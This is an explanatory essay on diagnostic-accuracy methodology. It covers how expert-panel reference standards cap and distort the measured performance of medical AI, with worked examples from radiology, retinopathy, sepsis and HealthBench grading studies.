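# Can AI be shown to outperform the expert panel that defines its reference standard?

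## What is a reference standard, and in what sense can an expert panel be wrong?

Researchers test a new diagnostic tool by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the method a study uses to decide what is true of each case. Machine-learning researchers call this ground truth. For some diseases, the reference standard is a biopsy or a laboratory test. For many others, no decisive test exists or nobody ran one, so researchers use an expert panel, a group of clinicians whose combined opinion is treated as the truth.

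A dental study from February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, is a typical case. The investigators asked ChatGPT-5 to find signs of disease around the tips of tooth roots on X-rays. Three oral radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, read the same X-rays without seeing the AI's answers or each other's. They discussed any case they disagreed on, and if they still disagreed, the majority decided. The panel's final answer is called the consensus label. If ChatGPT-5 called a tooth healthy and the consensus label was "diseased", the study counted that as an AI error, even if the tooth was actually healthy.

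### What the scores measure

Suppose a panel has labelled 100 X-rays and a model has read the same 100, with these results:

| | Panel: diseased | Panel: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: diseased | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Model: healthy | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of cases with the disease, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model catches (18 of 20, or 90%), and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears (72 of 80, also 90%). A patient who already has a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease (18 of 26, or 69%), and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are healthy (72 of 74, or 97%). Predictive values change with prevalence even when the model stays the same. With 20 diseased cases among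 1,000, this model would correctly flag 18 cases and wrongly flag 98, so its positive predictive value would fall to 16%.

All of these figures depend on the column headings being correct. The model matches the consensus label on 90 of 100 cases, so its measured accuracy is 90%. Its true accuracy, the share of cases on which it matches the patient's actual state, could be higher or lower. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference with a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. Any other reference standard is imperfect and biases the scores of any test compared with it.

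Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, proposes that researchers who compare a model with something that does not qualify as a reference standard should use the term "agreement" instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The rule is sensible, but someone must decide what qualifies. Mermel relies on the opinion and practice of the medical, laboratory and regulatory community, so a panel of experts can become a reference standard because other experts accept it as one.

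### How a panel reaches its answer

Panels are common where no single test can settle the diagnosis and a clinician has to weigh the patient's history, an examination, images and perhaps what happened later. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used one. More than a third concerned psychiatric disorders, and half of those were about dementia. Heart and lung disease were the next most common subjects. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used panels of two and 18 used panels of three, which seems few for diagnoses hard enough to need a panel.

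The simplest procedure is a majority vote. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency physicians read each heart tracing. A label required three matching answers, and a cardiologist decided when there was no majority. Other panels talk until they agree. The five clinicians in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* discussed 110 images until they were unanimous on each. The investigators did not record anyone's first opinion, so nobody can now tell which images the clinicians initially disagreed about. Some panels refer disputed cases to a senior colleague. For part of *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, two senior physicians labelled each report and a third decided when they could not agree. Settling a disputed case, by discussion or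 by a further expert, is called adjudication.

Each procedure can go wrong in its own way. Two voters can overlook the same thing. In a meeting, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns, "strong personalities" can carry the group. A tie-breaker leaves the hardest cases to one person's opinion. The label also depends on what the panel is shown. The emergency physicians saw only the tracing, with no symptoms, blood tests or outcomes, so their label records what the tracing looked like to them, not whether the patient was having a heart attack. Bertens and colleagues found 17 different combinations of procedure, and 67 of the 81 studies left out key information about theirs, so readers often cannot check for these problems.

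In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested whether the choice of procedure changes the labels for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Their AI models are long out of date, but the experiment on the graders is still useful. Three retina specialists first graded 1,813 photographs separately, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form, and the team recorded the majority grade. The same three then went over every photograph on which their grades differed until they agreed.

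Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, about 6%, and raised the severity in 97 of those. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs moderate or worse. The majority vote had graded 185 of these (88.1%) moderate or worse, and the individual specialists had done so for between 74.4% and 82.1%. A model that flagged the other 25 would have been wrong when judged against the majority vote and right when judged against the grades after discussion, even though the same three experts graded the same photographs both times.

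The choice of reference standard also affected the models' scores. Krause and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An older model scored 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the grades reached by discussion, while a newer one scored 0.986 against both. The newer model's improvement therefore looked nearly a third larger when measured against the discussed grades.

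The percentages cannot show that discussion is more accurate than voting, because the discussed grade was the standard and the vote could at best match it. The reasons for the changes are better evidence. The specialists recognised dust spots and lens artefacts that had been mistaken for lesions, and any of them would presumably have accepted the correction once a colleague pointed at the spot. Other changes arose because the official scale was ambiguous, for instance about whether a photograph with many haemorrhages is moderate or severe. The three specialists had to decide where to draw the line, working out finer definitions as they went along, and looking harder at the retina would not have settled the question.

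### Facts, conventions and judgements

Whether a panel can be wrong depends on what it is deciding. A lung clot or a cancer is either present or absent, whatever three radiologists make of the scan, so other evidence can in principle show that the panel was wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, an October 2026 study of eye tumours, scored the AI against tissue examined under a microscope. It treated agreement with the consensus of three specialists, who had not seen the tissue results, as a separate outcome. Tissue results can also be wrong, since a biopsy can miss the diseased spot, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out. That makes a panel's error harder to prove, but "the panel was wrong about this tumour" still has a clear meaning, even if nobody ever collects the sample that would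 prove it.

Disease grades and sleep stages are partly conventions. For *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* (2026), Domalpally, Chew and colleagues polled 11 experts on which scale should define macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age, when developers test screening AI. The experts chose the Beckman classification, under which the disease is "intermediate" if a deposit beneath the retina is wider than 125 micrometres, although nothing in the eye changes at that width. A colour photograph and a cross-sectional scan can give different widths for the same deposit, so the experts decided to use the photograph when both show it. They did not agree on whether the scan alone can establish a change in pigment.

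A panel that applies this scale can make real errors by overlooking a deposit, measuring it badly, or treating two similar eyes differently. It cannot be wrong in the same way about the 125-micrometre threshold, which is part of the scale. The experts favoured Beckman partly because its stages predict progression, but someone who objected that the threshold predicts blindness poorly would be criticising the scale, not anyone's reading of an eye. Krause and colleagues used two definitions of swelling that needs referral in a single paper. In the photographs on which they tuned their model, fatty deposits counted if they were within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, but in the test photographs the limit was one.

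Judgements of quality are the most contested. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how chatbots answer health questions, uses an AI model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether an answer meets a given criterion, such as seeking missing context. To check that grader, physicians judged a large set of cases themselves, each pairing one answer with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases, most of them graded by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect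 on them.

Some of the disagreement looks like guesswork about missing facts. Better-written cases might reduce it, but such guesswork accounts for only about 3% of the variation. For the rest, if the better treatment plan is the one that leaves patients better off, a panel can be wrong about a plan just as it can be wrong about a clot. But if physicians who weigh risk and bluntness differently are each applying a defensible standard, a majority vote doesn't show that the minority is wrong. Probably each view is right for different questions, since outcomes can show that a plan harms people but not whether a reply hedged too much.

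### Five tools in one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how practitioners ran into these problems. For 11 months in 2019, the researchers followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported impressive figures, including an AUC of 0.989 for a tool that judges a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and 0.93 for a mammogram tool, 0.11 higher than the AUC for radiologists. The managers tested the tools on local cases labelled by experts they had chosen, and the results were disappointing for all five.

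Part of this was plainly due to faults in the tools. One that was supposed to outline brain tumours included half the scalp, an error that can be recognised without a gold standard. But when the managers displayed their own expert's outline, they began to disagree with it too. They also learned that the experts who labelled mammograms had worked without the patients' earlier images, which radiologists regard as malpractice in the clinic. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one manager said of the department's usual standard.

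For the two breast tools, biopsy or long-term follow-up could in principle show who was right, but the pilots mostly used a single radiologist's reading because the better evidence is expensive and often unavailable. For bone age and tumour borders, further testing could have added little. For the chest X-ray tool, the managers reclassified enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases were prioritised without any change in the patients' hearts.

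The hospital carried on with the bone-age, tumour and chest tools and left the two breast tools in doubt. Oddly, the tools with a hard check stalled while two without one went forward, partly because the managers thought so little of their current methods. This was one hospital with tools from 2019, so it is poor evidence about how good today's systems are, but the problem with the labels does not depend on the age of the tools.

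### When the panel itself is split

If some labels are firmer than others, a single overall score hides the difference. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects comparisons. Suppose each expert sides with the majority with probability *p*. Another expert with the same training should then match the majority label at the same rate. If *p* is 0.9, that expert has a 99% chance of matching at least 80 of 100 labels. If *p* is 0.6, the chance is about 1.6 in 100,000. Flipping a coin would match 50 on average in both cases, so a trained radiologist's score on contested cases is hard to distinguish from chance.

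They then tested AI models on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled and three others had read. One task was to spot support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On the 345 images where all five agreed, the three other radiologists matched the label 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 matched it 72%. On the 50 images where the five split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. A test made up only of split cases would have made Gemini 3 look nearly as good as the radiologists, even though it was much worse on the unanimous cases.

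Their result for enlarged hearts looks more dramatic but deserves less weight. Gemini 3 had an F1 (a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.66 overall, against the radiologists' 0.68, and 0.35 on the unanimous images, against their 0.70. But only about 6 of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so a few false positives are enough to lower F1 sharply. The accuracy gap was smaller, with 91% for Gemini 3 and 98% for the radiologists.

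Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of panel agreement, especially when overall scores fall below 80%. This is good advice, but they treat the majority label as the correct answer, so by "certainty" they mean agreement, and five radiologists can agree and still be wrong. A model that reads images more accurately than the panel would have the most room to show it on cases that split the panel, but scoring against the majority label is least able to reveal that advantage there.

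### Better than whom?

"Better than doctors" can mean better than the average reader (a clinician whose answers researchers compare with the AI's), the best reader, or the readers' majority vote. Krause and colleagues reported that, for retinal disease graded moderate or worse, the three specialists had an average sensitivity of 77%, the best of them reached 82.1%, and their majority vote reached 88.1%, all with a specificity of about 99%. At that specificity, a model with a sensitivity of 80% would be better than the average reader but worse than the best one. A model with a sensitivity of 85% would be better than the best reader but worse than the majority vote.

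Doctors can outperform every individual doctor by pooling their answers, so it is less impressive when an algorithm does the same. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and none of them caught more than 76.4% of the diseased ones alone. Their majority vote caught 83.8%, more than the best retina specialist, but with a few more false alarms. Sensitivity alone cannot settle a comparison because it does not count false alarms. Krause's algorithm caught 97.1%, more than any reader or either vote, but it wrongly flagged nearly 8% of the photographs that the panel had graded below moderate, against about 1% for each specialist. The team claimed only that it was on par with individual doctors.

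"Better than the panel" means the model is right about patients more often than the panel's combined opinion is. In this study, the consensus the panel reached after discussion scores 100% by definition. No model can score higher, so showing that one is better requires evidence from outside the panel.

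## Why can no model score above the panel that marks it?

A panel's consensus label scores 100% by definition, so a model that was always right would score below any panel that made mistakes. The gap depends on how often the panel errs, whether it tends to miss disease or see disease that isn't there, and how common the disease is.

### Three readers who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose three readers answer a yes/no question for which both answers are equally common. Each reader is right on 80% of cases, and their errors are independent, so one reader's mistake on a case doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. All three are right on 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so their majority vote is right on 89.6%.

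A perfect model matches the vote only where the vote is right, so its measured accuracy is 89.6%. An imperfect model can match the vote in two ways. Both can be right, or both can be wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, the panel's is *b*, and their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = *a*·*b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the panel is right more than half the time, this figure rises with *a* and reaches its maximum, *b*, when *a* = 1. So the best score a model can expect is the panel's true accuracy.

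| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth reader, as good as the other three | 80% | 73.8% |
| A model as accurate as the panel | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| A model more accurate than the panel | 95% | 85.6% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 89.6% |
| The panel's own vote | 89.6% | 100% |

The model with a true accuracy of 95% makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the panel and still scores 14 points below it. Comparing the model with the fourth reader, who is not on the panel, is sounder because the panel's errors lower both scores without changing their order, although they shrink a true lead of 15 points to 12. A study like this will therefore understate a model's lead over the average reader but can still show that the lead exists. It cannot show that the model is better than the panel, whatever the model scores.

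All of this assumes that the model's errors are independent of the panel's. A model that copied the panel, including its mistakes, would score 100%, though its true accuracy would be 89.6%. Sharing only some of the panel's mistakes can also raise a model's score.

### Rare diseases

Medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity, and there the damage can be much worse. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived what happens to both. Call the prevalence *p*, the model's sensitivity and specificity Se and Sp, and the panel's SeR and SpR. The panel's positive labels fall on the diseased patients it catches, who make up *p*·SeR of all patients, and on the healthy patients it wrongly flags, who make up (1 − *p*)(1 − SpR). Measured sensitivity is the share of these patients that the model flags too. The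 model flags a fraction Se of the diseased ones and, if its errors are independent of the panel's, a fraction 1 − Sp of the healthy ones. Hence

measured sensitivity = [*p*·Se·SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / [*p*·SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − SpR)]

For a perfect model, Se and Sp are both 1, and the formula reduces to *p*·SeR / [*p*·SeR + (1 − *p*)(1 − SpR)]. This is the share of the panel's positive labels that are correct, or the panel's positive predictive value. Take a disease that affects 5% of patients and a panel with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would be a respectable panel. Among 10,000 patients, a perfect model would get these results:

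| | Panel: diseased | Panel: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model: diseased | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Perfect model: healthy | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The model's measured sensitivity is 450 out of 925, or about 49%. It appears to miss half of all disease because the 475 healthy patients whom the panel wrongly flagged count as cases the model missed. Its measured specificity is 99.4%, and its measured accuracy is 94.75%, the same as the panel's true accuracy.

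If half the patients in the sample had the disease, the same model marked by the same panel would have a measured sensitivity of 94.7% and a measured specificity of 90.5%. Two studies of one perfect model could therefore report sensitivities of 49% and 95% without either team making a calculation error.

Subtil and colleagues also calculated how far each measured figure falls below the true one. Measured sensitivity is too low only if the panel raises false alarms, and measured specificity is too low only if the panel misses disease. Both shortfalls grow in proportion to Se + Sp − 1, a common summary of how good a test is, so a panel's errors lower a good model's scores more than a poor one's. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would have a measured sensitivity of 48.9% against the panel above, slightly higher than the perfect model's 48.6%, because some of its false alarms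 would coincide with the panel's by chance. Its measured accuracy, 85.8%, would still be much lower than the perfect model's. The ceiling applies to overall accuracy but not to measured sensitivity, since a model that flagged everybody would have a measured sensitivity of 100%.

When a panel misses cases of disease, a test that detects them appears less specific than it is. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of 100 diseased and 100 healthy people and a reference standard that detects 80 of the diseased, with no false positives. A new test detects 95 of the diseased, also with no false positives. The reference standard missed 19 of those 95 people, so they count as false positives for the new test, and its measured specificity is 84% instead of 100%.

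Lim and colleagues think this happened to a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection common in northeast Thailand. Judged against bacterial culture, the test had a specificity of only 73%, and researchers discarded it. A statistical model fitted to the results of several tests suggested that culture finds only about 62% of infections and that the discarded test's specificity was about 95%. Those figures are estimates that depend on the model's assumptions, including that culture's specificity is 100%. If culture does miss that many infections, a test that correctly detects them will appear to give many false positives.

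### An AI that was better than the panel

The effect is easiest to see when a study can check its expert panel against firmer evidence. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) used 100 chest X-rays in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*. Half came from patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology, and half from people with normal CT scans. The team took majority votes from groups of seven expert radiologists, asked ten other radiologists to read the same X-rays, and ran a commercial AI tool on them. They then scored the ten radiologists and the AI tool twice, once against the majority votes and once against the diagnoses from pathology and CT.

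| | Scored against pathology and CT | Scored against the seven-expert vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI: sensitivity | 82.6% | 94.6% |
| AI: specificity | 100% | 85.5% |
| AI: accuracy | 91.0% | 88.6% |
| Radiologists alone: accuracy | 80.3% | 86.5% |
| Radiologists with the AI: accuracy | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Seven-expert vote: accuracy | 84.3% | 100% (by definition) |

The AI was right more often than the panel, by nearly seven percentage points. A study that used the panel's vote as its only reference standard would have put the AI 11 points behind and reported that it wrongly flagged about one healthy person in seven. But the AI flagged none of the people with normal scans, so every one of those "false alarms" was a patient with proven cancer whom the panel had voted healthy.

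The AI's lead over the ten radiologists fell from 10.7 points by the firmer standard to 2.1 by the panel's vote. If errors had been independent, the lead would have been about six points, so some of the loss must come from radiologists and experts missing the same cancers. The AI shared some of these errors, which is why its measured accuracy is above the panel's true accuracy of 84.3%. The vote also understated how much the AI helped radiologists who used it, since their accuracy rose 4.6 points by the firmer standard but only half a point by the vote.

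The AI's specificity would probably be less than perfect in a clinic, because the study is small and people with completely normal CT scans are easier to clear than the patients a hospital usually sees. This matters little for the comparison between the two columns, which use the same X-rays and answers and differ only in the reference standard.

Sepsis has no equivalent of a pathologist's report, so the evidence there is less direct. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, studied a blood test meant to tell sepsis from inflammation without infection in 447 critically ill adults. Three clinicians diagnosed each patient from their records. The test's AUC was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom all three agreed with each other and with the investigators at the hospital, 0.852 for the 410 with at least a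 majority diagnosis, and 0.818 for all 447, with the undecided patients forced into one group or the other.

McHugh and colleagues then treated the 290 diagnoses as correct and randomly flipped some of them, at rates they estimated from the clinicians' disagreements. The AUC fell to 0.839 and 0.815, close to what they had observed in the larger groups. Among the 93 patients with pneumonia or a similar infection, where the panel was unanimous on fewer than half, they predicted an AUC of 0.68 and observed 0.67.

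The match is impressive, and the simulations are consistent with panel error as the cause of the lower AUC. But they can't rule out that the test did worse because patients who divide clinicians are also harder for a blood test. That would lower the AUC even if the panel had made no errors. The team also included employees of the company that makes the test.

### Correcting the score

If we know how the panel's errors distort a model's score, we can correct for them. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* (Habibzadeh, 2022) gives an example in which an established test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, both measured against a gold standard. Compared with that test, a new test appears to have a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 77%. Correcting for the established test's errors estimates the new test's true sensitivity at 95% and its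 specificity at 80%. The corrected sensitivity has a confidence interval of 77% to 100%, wider than the 90% to 100% that comparing the new test directly with the gold standard in 400 people would have given.

The method works because someone has already measured the established test's accuracy. Few expert panels have a known sensitivity and specificity, and measuring them requires the same evidence that researchers lacked when they turned to a panel. The algebra also assumes that errors are independent, which was plainly not true of Huh's X-rays. This kind of correction could still be useful when investigators can afford biopsies for one group of patients but not for the next, provided the two groups are similar.

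Without such outside evidence, the score is ambiguous, and a larger study does not help. The FDA, the US regulator, wrote its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) for companies seeking approval of new tests. According to the guidance, poor agreement with an imperfect comparator may mean that the new test is worse than the comparator or that it is better, and there is "no statistical solution" for determining which. The guidance recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, and Mermel made a similar recommendation for AI 14 years later. The FDA adds that two tests can agree well and both be poor.

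Changing the name does not help a developer who has to reach a fixed target. In simulations by McHugh and colleagues, a perfect test failed more than 99.999% of the time when the trial required 99% sensitivity and the comparator misclassified 5% of patients. A buyer or regulator who sets a target like that first needs to know whether the reference standard is accurate enough for any test to reach it.

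### "Clinician-level agreement" on HealthBench

Some evaluations collect so few opinions per case that they barely have a panel. OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 yes/no judgements from physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met", was 0.709. HealthBench's developers concluded that the grader had reached "clinician-level agreement".

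*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI should be tested on what happens to patients, asks what this phrase can mean. More than 90% of the judgements concern cases that exactly two clinicians labelled. When the two disagree, neither label has a majority, so there is no consensus label to compare anyone with. HealthBench's developers instead measured how often GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians across all the cases and compared this with how often clinicians agreed with one another.

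Kaul and Khurshid used the 5,105 items that asked whether an answer was free of factual errors. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians labelled every item, with "yes" meaning the grader found no errors.

| GPT-4.1 | The two clinicians | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 |
| Yes | Disagree | 1,050 |
| Yes | Both no | 246 |
| No | Both yes | 221 |
| No | Disagree | 208 |
| No | Both no | 205 |

The two clinicians gave the same label on 75.4% of the items, and GPT-4.1 matched a given clinician's label 78.5% of the time. By this measure GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians slightly better than they agree with each other. All three gave the same label on 3,380 items, or 66.2%. Assume they were right on every one of those. Then consider two possible truths about the rest:

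| | GPT-4.1's accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 is wrong on every other item | 66.2% | about 88% |
| GPT-4.1 is right on every other item | 100% | 78.5% |

Both scenarios produce the same table of agreement. In the first, the clinicians are far more accurate than the grader, and in the second, the grader is perfect and the clinicians get more than a fifth of their labels wrong. Neither extreme is likely, as the second requires both clinicians to be wrong on the same 467 items. But we cannot tell from the labels where the truth lies between them, and even this range assumes that the three graders are always right when they agree. Kaul and Khurshid are right that agreement alone cannot establish the grader's accuracy.

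GPT-4.1 found no errors in 88% of the items, while 79% of the clinicians' labels reported none. A grader that always answered "no errors" would match 78.8% of the clinicians' labels, marginally more than GPT-4.1 does. The FDA discourages relying on overall agreement alone for this reason. Macro F1 is a better measure because it gives the rarer answer equal weight. On these items, the grader that always answers "no errors" would score about 0.44, GPT-4.1 scores about 0.62, and one clinician scored against the other gets about 0.63. HealthBench's claim therefore holds up as a claim about agreement.

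It is less reassuring for anyone who needs the grader to catch mistakes. Both clinicians found a factual error in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of them. Either the grader missed more than half of the errors that two physicians had each spotted, or pairs of physicians repeatedly saw errors that were not there. The first explanation seems more likely, but someone would have to check those 246 answers against medical evidence to find out. Neither HealthBench nor its later companion, HealthBench Professional, includes such a check.

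## When do the panel's errors make a model look better than it is?

In the running example, a model whose errors are independent of the panel's has an expected score of at most 89.6%. An imitator that gives the panel's answer on 95% of cases, whether or not the panel is right, would score 95% against the panel's vote. Its true accuracy is only 85.6%, because it is right on 95% of the cases the panel gets right and on 5% of those the panel gets wrong. A perfect model would score 89.6%, so the study would wrongly rank the imitator above it.

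Call the model's true accuracy *a*, the panel's *b*, and the share of cases that both get wrong *w*. Both are then right on *a* + *b* − 1 + *w* of cases, and adding the cases where they agree on a wrong answer gives

measured accuracy = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*w*

For a given true accuracy, each percentage point of errors that a model shares with the panel adds two points to its score. The imitator and the panel are both wrong on 9.9% of cases. If the imitator's errors were independent of the panel's, both would be wrong on 1.5% of cases and the imitator would score 78.2%.

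This reversal also occurs in the chest X-ray study by Huh and colleagues, where the AI scored 88.6% against a panel that was right on 84.3% of X-rays. According to the formula, the AI and the panel must have missed the same cancers on about 6.7% of X-rays, compared with 1.4% if their errors had been independent. A perfect model would have scored 84.3%, about four points lower than this AI, even though the AI missed one cancer in six.

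Sensitivity and specificity can be inflated too. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 30% of them with the disease. The labels had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the model had 80% for both. The model's scores depend heavily on how far its errors overlap with those in the labels:

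| Overlap of errors | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 61.8% | 74.2% |
| Independent | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| As much as possible | 91.2% | 89.4% |

The paper reports 81.6% and 95.2% for the greatest overlap, but those figures use the number of the model's answers as the denominator rather than the number of labels. The table instead follows the paper's own definitions.

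The model and the panel will inevitably share some errors because a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. Training can add more if the same panel labels both the training and test cases, because a model that learns the panel's habitual mistakes is marked correct for repeating them. Clinicians who trained in the same way may have the same habits. The model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as regularly calling a harmless shadow pneumonia, but not random slips.

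### Fifty knees, labelled twice

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, examined how the choice of labels affects a study of whether AI helps people. They recruited Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, because some projects use non-experts with AI support to label images cheaply. Of the 68 who enrolled, 51 completed both sessions, judging the same 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis once alone and once with an AI, in random order, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students answered before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

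The X-rays came from a public repository where each knee has a grade from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), with grade 1 meaning doubtful. The team chose 25 knees with grade 0 and 25 with grade 2 or above. The AI was a small image classifier trained on other X-rays and labels from the same repository, also excluding grade 1. The team wanted an assistant that students had reason to doubt, so they picked images on which its answers matched the labels 35 times out of 50, with eight missed cases and seven false alarms.

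One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the 50 images without seeing the old labels or anyone's answers, and resolved their disagreements in a meeting. Of the 25 knees the repository had labeled healthy, they graded six as healthy (grade 0), 14 as doubtful (grade 1) and five as diseased (grade 2 or above). Of the 25 it had labeled diseased, they graded 16 as diseased and nine as doubtful. The main analysis dropped the 23 doubtful knees and kept the other 27, of which 21 were diseased.

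AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. When the same answers were scored against the new panel's labels, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer with and without the AI (1 means no effect).

| Labels | Images | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
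|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 1.23 (1.08–1.40) | 0.002 |
| New panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 0.178 |
| Repository, same 27 images | 27 | 1.14 (0.98–1.32) | 0.087 |
| Repository, the other 23 images | 23 | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) | < 0.001 |
| New panel, grade 1 counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| New panel, grade 1 counted as diseased | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The drop from 1.23 to 1.16 came from leaving images out, so it doesn't show that better labels exposed a false benefit. On the same 27 images, the repository's labels give a slightly smaller effect than the new ones. Having fewer images also makes any effect harder to detect. Raw accuracy is a poor guide here because a student who called all 27 knees diseased would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 4.6 points under the new labels and 4.9 points under the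 old ones, but the specificity half rests on six knees.

Keeping all 50 images is a fairer test of the labels. The effect disappears if grade 1 counts as healthy and shrinks to 1.11 if it counts as diseased. So relabelling weakens the case for the AI, but how much depends on how the analysis treats knees that experts can't classify as healthy or diseased.

Most of the students' gain under the repository's labels came from the 23 doubtful images. On these, after seeing the AI's verdict, students corrected 116 wrong answers and changed 26 right answers to wrong ones. But an answer counted as right if it matched the repository's label of healthy or diseased, and the new panel would put these knees in neither group. The AI had learned from the repository's labels, so its verdicts moved students towards them.

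Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI was especially likely to repeat the repository's errors. The AI agreed with the repository on 17 of the 28 images where the new panel disagreed with it (61%), and on 18 of the 22 where the panel agreed (82%). The new panel changed five knees from healthy to diseased, and the AI had already called three of them diseased. However, the team had chosen the images to balance the AI's errors, so we can't tell from this sample how often it would copy the repository on ordinary knees.

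The new labels aren't clearly better either. Before their meeting, the three readers agreed on the exact grade only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their grades were also higher on average than the repository's, which may just mean they were stricter.

Other findings also changed with the labels. The share of answers in which a student accepted a wrong AI verdict fell from 15.6% to 7.8%, partly because some images were dropped and partly because the labels changed. Extraverted students were less accurate by the repository's labels, but not by the new panel's. With 51 students and several traits tested, such links are unreliable whichever labels are used.

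### Labellers who have seen the AI's answer

Mistakes can also pass from the AI to the panel. Panel members who see the AI's answer before giving their own may adopt its errors, which are then scored as correct.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's score changes when the people who label the reference standard see its suggestions. Their preregistered experiment used a non-medical task and 410 online workers. In the main part, workers assigned themes such as mistrust of vaccines to 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had no help, and the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79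 when workers saw its suggestions instead.

Some of that rise may be real improvement, since a suggestion can help a worker notice a theme they had overlooked. The experiment had no independent record of the correct labels, so it couldn't distinguish workers correcting their mistakes from workers copying GPT-4. But the labels changed a lot. Workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotations without help and in 19 with GPT-4's suggestions.

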